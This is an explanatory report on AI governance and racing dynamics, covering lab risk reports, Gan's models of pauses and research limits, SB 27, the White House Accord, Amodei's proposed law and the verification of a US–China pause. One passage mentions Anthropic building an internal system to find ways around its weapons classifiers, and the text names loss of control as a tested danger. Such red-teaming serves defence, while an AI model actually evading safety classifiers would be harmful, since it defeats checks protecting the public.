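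Anthropic's regular risk reports go further and are somewhat more burdensome. It publishes one every three to six months, with sensitive details removed, and version 3.4 requires it to show the complete text to at least 200 employees. Outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information a safety researcher would consider important, although the trust can ask for a review at any time. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. It does not have to wait for those comments before going ahead.

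Anthropic also publishes safety goals with target dates, which it describes as public targets and not firm commitments. One was to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outside testers in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Public goals make it embarrassing to neglect safety work, but Anthropic chooses the goals and grades itself, which gives it some reason to choose goals it expects to reach.

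This kind of disclosure makes a model safer only if someone acts on it. About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside party to check whether it followed its main procedures. The review does not cover whether its decisions were sound, so a lab could pass it and still release a dangerous model. Even so, these small disclosures prepare for larger promises, because a rival that would slow down in exchange for Anthropic's restraint first needs to know who at Anthropic can order a pause, who can end one, and how it would learn that either had happened.

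## Choosing government rules when other countries may not follow

A company's promise binds only that company, while a government can impose the same requirement on every lab in its territory. Those labs then don't fall behind one another by complying, but foreign labs can keep working at full speed.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a foreign rival limits what a government can do. Without a rival, the rule that suits the labs best would cut research from 50% of their computing power to 0.06%. Gan then adds a second country that starts six months behind and never slows down. It overtakes the first after about 13.6 months. To stay ahead until it finishes, the leading country must keep research at 0.85% or more, and a share of about 2.5% gives the best chance of avoiding a catastrophe in either country. A government with a foreign rival can therefore still slow its labs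 a great deal, though less than it could without one.

The leader has this much room because its discoveries supply 81% of the follower's early progress. Gan derives that share, which nobody has measured, from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the lead and the catch-up time.

### Testing models and limiting research

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that the United States regulate frontier models as it does aircraft. A government agency or government-authorised private testers would check each model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Like Europe's rules, these could cover foreign models sold in the United States, but not those that foreign labs build for use elsewhere.

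Other rules limit research directly. SB 27, a California bill introduced on December 8, 2026, would do so from April 2027. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for frontier research. For a set period after finishing a model, those developers also could not use it to automate that research, although they could still test and sell the model. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors.

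Such rules differ in what a regulator has to observe and in how well they work when another country keeps racing. The table lists what a regulator has to observe under each rule, taken from Gan's paper on risk ceilings, and Gan's estimates of the chance of catastrophe in either country. The third column assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes, for example because it can then defend against the other's AI. The last column assumes that both countries carry on to the end.

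| Rule in the leading country | What a regulator has to observe | Catastrophe if the first finisher ends the danger | Catastrophe if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with research computing power moved to safety | That capability research has stopped and safety research has replaced it | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of computing power for research, 25% for safety | How labs divide their computing power | 41% | 86% |
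| 25% for safety, taken from customers | How labs divide their computing power | 57% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with all computing power serving customers | That nobody is training or improving models | 71% | 96% |
| Delay before new models can help with research | Which model researchers use | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | The risk itself, as outside assessors judge it | 97% | 99% |

If the first to finish ends the danger, the last two rules are worse than having no rule. Without a foreign rival, they would lower the leading country's chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68% and 65%, respectively. But they slow the leader most near the end, when its AI is most capable and most dangerous. The follower then catches up, with very powerful AI but half as much safety research. A fixed limit on research instead spreads the delay over the whole period.

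These figures depend on a scenario in which full-speed development is 75% likely to end in catastrophe, so they are useful mainly for comparing the rules. Even the order of the rules differs between the two columns, but the comparison does show that a regulator cannot choose a rule by its effect on domestic labs alone.

### Prices, subsidies and a public developer

A government could instead change labs' costs. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a model in which developers divide their spending between performance, which helps them compete, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. When the developers are alike, making computing power more expensive improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Otherwise the higher price reduces safety more than performance.

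They also find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster as low as one likes. Choosing the recipient is difficult, however, because a subsidy usually helps if the developer is much more concerned about safety than its competitors, but often makes a disaster more likely if it is only somewhat more concerned.

When other countries may not follow, a subsidy has an advantage over a tax. A national tax on computing power raises costs for domestic labs but not for foreign ones. A subsidy for safety research costs taxpayers money but doesn't slow the labs that receive it.

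A government could also build AI itself and do so cautiously. In the earlier example of two labs dividing their budgets between speed and safety, a larger budget mainly helps the cautious developer arrive first. With equal budgets, a lab that commits to spending only 5% on speed cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, but it arrives first only 29% of the time. Suppose instead that a public developer has four times its rival's budget and spends 5% of it on speed, which equals 20% of the rival's budget. The rival then does best to spend about 18% of its budget on speed. The public developer arrives first 53% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 11%.

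This works only if the government stays cautious. A government alarmed by a foreign rival could order its own developer to speed up, and no regulator would have authority over that government. Amodei doubts that either governments or companies can safely have AI this powerful entirely to themselves.

### Disclosing capabilities and sharing knowledge

Fudenberg and Koh's model showed that labs are harder to hold to a common pace when they can hide new capabilities from each other. A government can require labs to report what their unreleased models can do. Who receives the reports matters a great deal if foreign labs learn from what American labs publish. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate at which discoveries reach the follower lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Confidential reports to a national evaluator would let a government compare its labs without helping foreign labs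 catch up sooner.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, argues for deliberately sharing some knowledge with a competitor. It models a leader and a laggard competing to develop AI that would transform the balance of power. The laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power as long as they keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons, and nine have.

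Paying the laggard to stay out would be simpler, but it may not work between states because no court can enforce the deal. The laggard can take a single payment and keep racing. If the payments come in instalments, the leader will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and a laggard that expects this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep the deal.

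The bargain therefore depends on the size of the gap. When both the prize for coming first and the gains from ordinary AI advances are large, the laggard has to be close enough to worry the leader, but it can also be too close. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

Sharing discoveries that make AI more capable would shorten the leader's lead and conflict with the export controls that Amodei and many others want. Sharing safety methods avoids much of this conflict. If both countries carry on to the end in Gan's scenario, a 12-month American pause leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe. The chance falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety advances.

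### How the fear of falling behind has shaped policy

The European Union has already delayed part of its AI Act. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, and most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some systems.

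Competitiveness was a large part of the case for waiting. In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI lab Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That September, Mario Draghi, who wrote an influential report for the EU on why its economy was falling behind, called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. The European Commission also had a practical reason to wait, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

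The argument that the duties hurt competitiveness is weaker than it looks for companies that sell AI in Europe, because the duties also cover American and Chinese companies selling there. It is stronger for European banks and employers that use AI and compete with foreign firms outside Europe. The duties would not have slowed research on frontier models in either case. Fear of falling behind can evidently help delay rules that have little to do with frontier AI development.

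The US federal government has resisted AI rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that differing state laws would hold American companies back. In November 2026 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws. States have gone ahead with their own rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of these requirements limits how fast companies can develop AI, which may help explain why they passed.

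China has shown little interest in slowing down, as Gao Wen's reply to the American calls suggested. But the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. He wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. That may protect the American lead, but it also means asking China to accept limits on AI development while the United States is already holding it back.

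### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Gan describes its four layers: each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team checks that these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The accord has no penalties, does not require companies to publish the audits, and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Its text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

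Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from speeding up. The threshold for delaying another month is still about 8.3%, since none of the four layers changes the number of labs, the discount rate, the size of the prize or how much arriving early helps a lab win it.

Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. If they led every lab to raise its safety research from 5% of computing power to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the computing power from customers, and this would limit the fall in risk. With the same safety effort and a common limit on research, the chance would be 4%.

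The accord may be more effective than this model predicts. If outside auditors and regular meetings let labs see one another's progress, each could hold back on the condition that the others did too, which Gan's calculation leaves out. But the accord does not require labs to share information about their progress.

### Amodei's plan for a law

In November Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts:

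- risk assessments by the labs
- mandatory testing and audits
- outside evaluators inside each lab, with access like an employee's
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one
- government power to hold back models that pose serious risks.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, believing it would be impossible to achieve and would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But the plan is a large change from the transparency laws that Anthropic supported in 2025.

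The wait is the part most likely to affect competition. Suppose a lab always had to do its research with the best model it had 90 days earlier. In Gan's scenario, where AI makes research ten times as fast by the end, a rough calculation puts arrival at about 21.5 months instead of 18. With a 60-day wait, it would be about 20.5 months. The delay is slightly longer than the wait because slower research also postpones the better models that would have sped up later research.

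If one lab accepted the 90-day wait alone, its chance of winning Gan's three-way contest would fall from 33% to 28%. If a law imposed the wait on all three labs, each would keep its 33% chance. If Chinese labs kept their full speed, a delay of 2.5 to 3.5 months would reduce an American lead of 4 to 8 months to between 0.5 and 5.5 months. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese labs would have fewer American advances to copy and the wait would apply only to much stronger models.

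The wait also resembles the delay rule that did badly in Gan's comparison. The AI Futures Project's example of such a rule is a nine-month delay, so a wait of two or three months should do much less harm. But like the longer delay, it slows the leader most when AI is improving fastest.

The plan has critics on both sides. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it was received coolly outside Anthropic. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October safety advocates had attacked a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that the company promised to revise it. Amodei later conceded that the draft went too far in overriding state laws. He now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed, according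 to *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

### Do such rules protect the leading labs?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping rules to suit themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that critics think a slowdown among the largest companies could entrench them just as many smaller firms are trying to catch up.

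The critics have a point about rules that cover everyone. Delaying every lab equally doesn't change the order in which they finish, so the lab that leads when the delay starts has a good chance of staying ahead. Rules with high fixed costs also fall hardest on small firms, as Europe's privacy law did.

An exemption for smaller firms can reverse the effect. Suppose a large lab has ten times as much computing power as a small one, and both put half of it into research. Under Gan's square-root rule, the large lab does research about 3.2 times as fast (√10). If a law caps the large lab's research at 15% of its computing power and exempts the small lab, the large lab has only three times as much computing power for research and is about 1.7 times as fast (√3). SB 27 has a similar exemption. It covers only developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and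 have trained at least one very large model. Such an exemption trades some safety for competition, because an exempt firm might eventually build a dangerous model too.

Sacks's objection is therefore a good reason to look closely at who pays and who is exempt, but Anthropic's interest in the outcome does not show whether the rules would work.

### What antitrust law allows

Labs would have less need of a law if they could agree among themselves to slow down, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A deal to release better products later could look like a deal to limit supply. Even the accord may raise this problem, because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that such meetings may attract antitrust concerns.

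Antitrust law leaves some room for companies to cooperate. Under Justice Department guidance, certain research ventures and standard-setting activities fall under a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks it makes sense to distinguish standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that exempting these standards would be harmless. If research slowed down, customers might get more computing power but would wait longer for better models.

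A law that sets the pace of AI development avoids most of the difficulty, because each lab obeys the government and doesn't need to make a deal with its rivals. This is one of the better arguments for legislation over a voluntary pact.

### Keeping foreign rivals from gaining

A government that slows domestic AI development can also take measures to slow the follower. In Gan's scenario, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the flow of discoveries to it lengthens that time to 14.9 months, so better security at American labs may slow it as much as tighter chip controls would. The United States also starts with a large advantage in computing power, which Parrack emphasises.

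Governments could also apply the common rule in more countries. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would adopt compatible safety rules, share chips and deny them to countries outside the coalition. Labs in member countries would face the same limits, and other countries would have a reason to join. The coalition would not bind China unless China chose to join, so it would reduce the competitive disadvantage but not remove it.

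### What an agreement with China would have to verify

In Gan's scenario, a leading country that pauses alone has to restart after 12 months or lose its lead, while two countries that pause together can pause for longer. If whoever finishes first ends the danger, the chance of catastrophe is 29% when the leader pauses alone, 27% when both countries pause for 12 months, and 7% when both pause for 24 months.

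The AI Futures Project's Plan A shows what checking such a pause could involve. The United States and China would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and labs would train models only in audited facilities. The pause would run from 2035 to 2040. Gan asks whether each country would keep to an agreement like this, using payoffs chosen for illustration:

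| | Payoff to one country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without inspections, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections change that because a country that catches the other cheating in time can restart its own research, which leaves both with a payoff of 1.0.

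1. Let q be the chance of catching a cheat in time. Cheating is worth 1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q), so keeping the agreement is at least as good when q is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%.
2. If inspectors would find a cheat at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has w months in which to respond, then q = 1 − exp(−mw). Reaching 32% requires m to be at least 0.383/w.
3. Inspections cost each country 27m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will pay for an m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. The agreement is therefore possible only if w is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months.

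Deterring cheating does not require near-certain detection, but it gets harder the longer the pause lasts. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster, even though the gap between the two countries' models has not changed.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up secretly | Average time in which inspectors must be able to find a cheat | Value of the agreement after paying for inspections |
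|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 0.70 |

Once the last column falls below 1.0, both countries would prefer to race. Gan puts that point at 18.9 months, far short of Plan A's five years.

How long the agreement lasts depends heavily on the terms. Halving the cost of inspections makes it last 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start. If a country needs two months to restart its research after catching the other cheating, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors can check it, cooperation is worth more and lasts 25.5 months. The time limit comes from growing computing power, so a treaty that also limited the number of chips would extend or remove that limit.

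Two nearly equal countries would find an agreement harder to reach. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could start at the original cost of inspections, but one could at half that cost. A country with a large advantage in computing power therefore has a reason to negotiate before the advantage shrinks.

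Greater danger does not always help sustain an agreement to pause, either. If the governments believed that racing from the start of the pause carried an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart development in response to cheating, and the follower would know it. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of joint safety research has made a race less dangerous. With inspections at their original cost, the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

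Gan's dates depend on invented payoffs and don't account for false alarms or the military secrets that inspectors might learn. Inspections can also deter cheating without reliably catching it. With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three. To keep its chance of success below 10% at the start of the pause, inspections would have to be about six times as intensive, and neither country would pay for that at the original cost.
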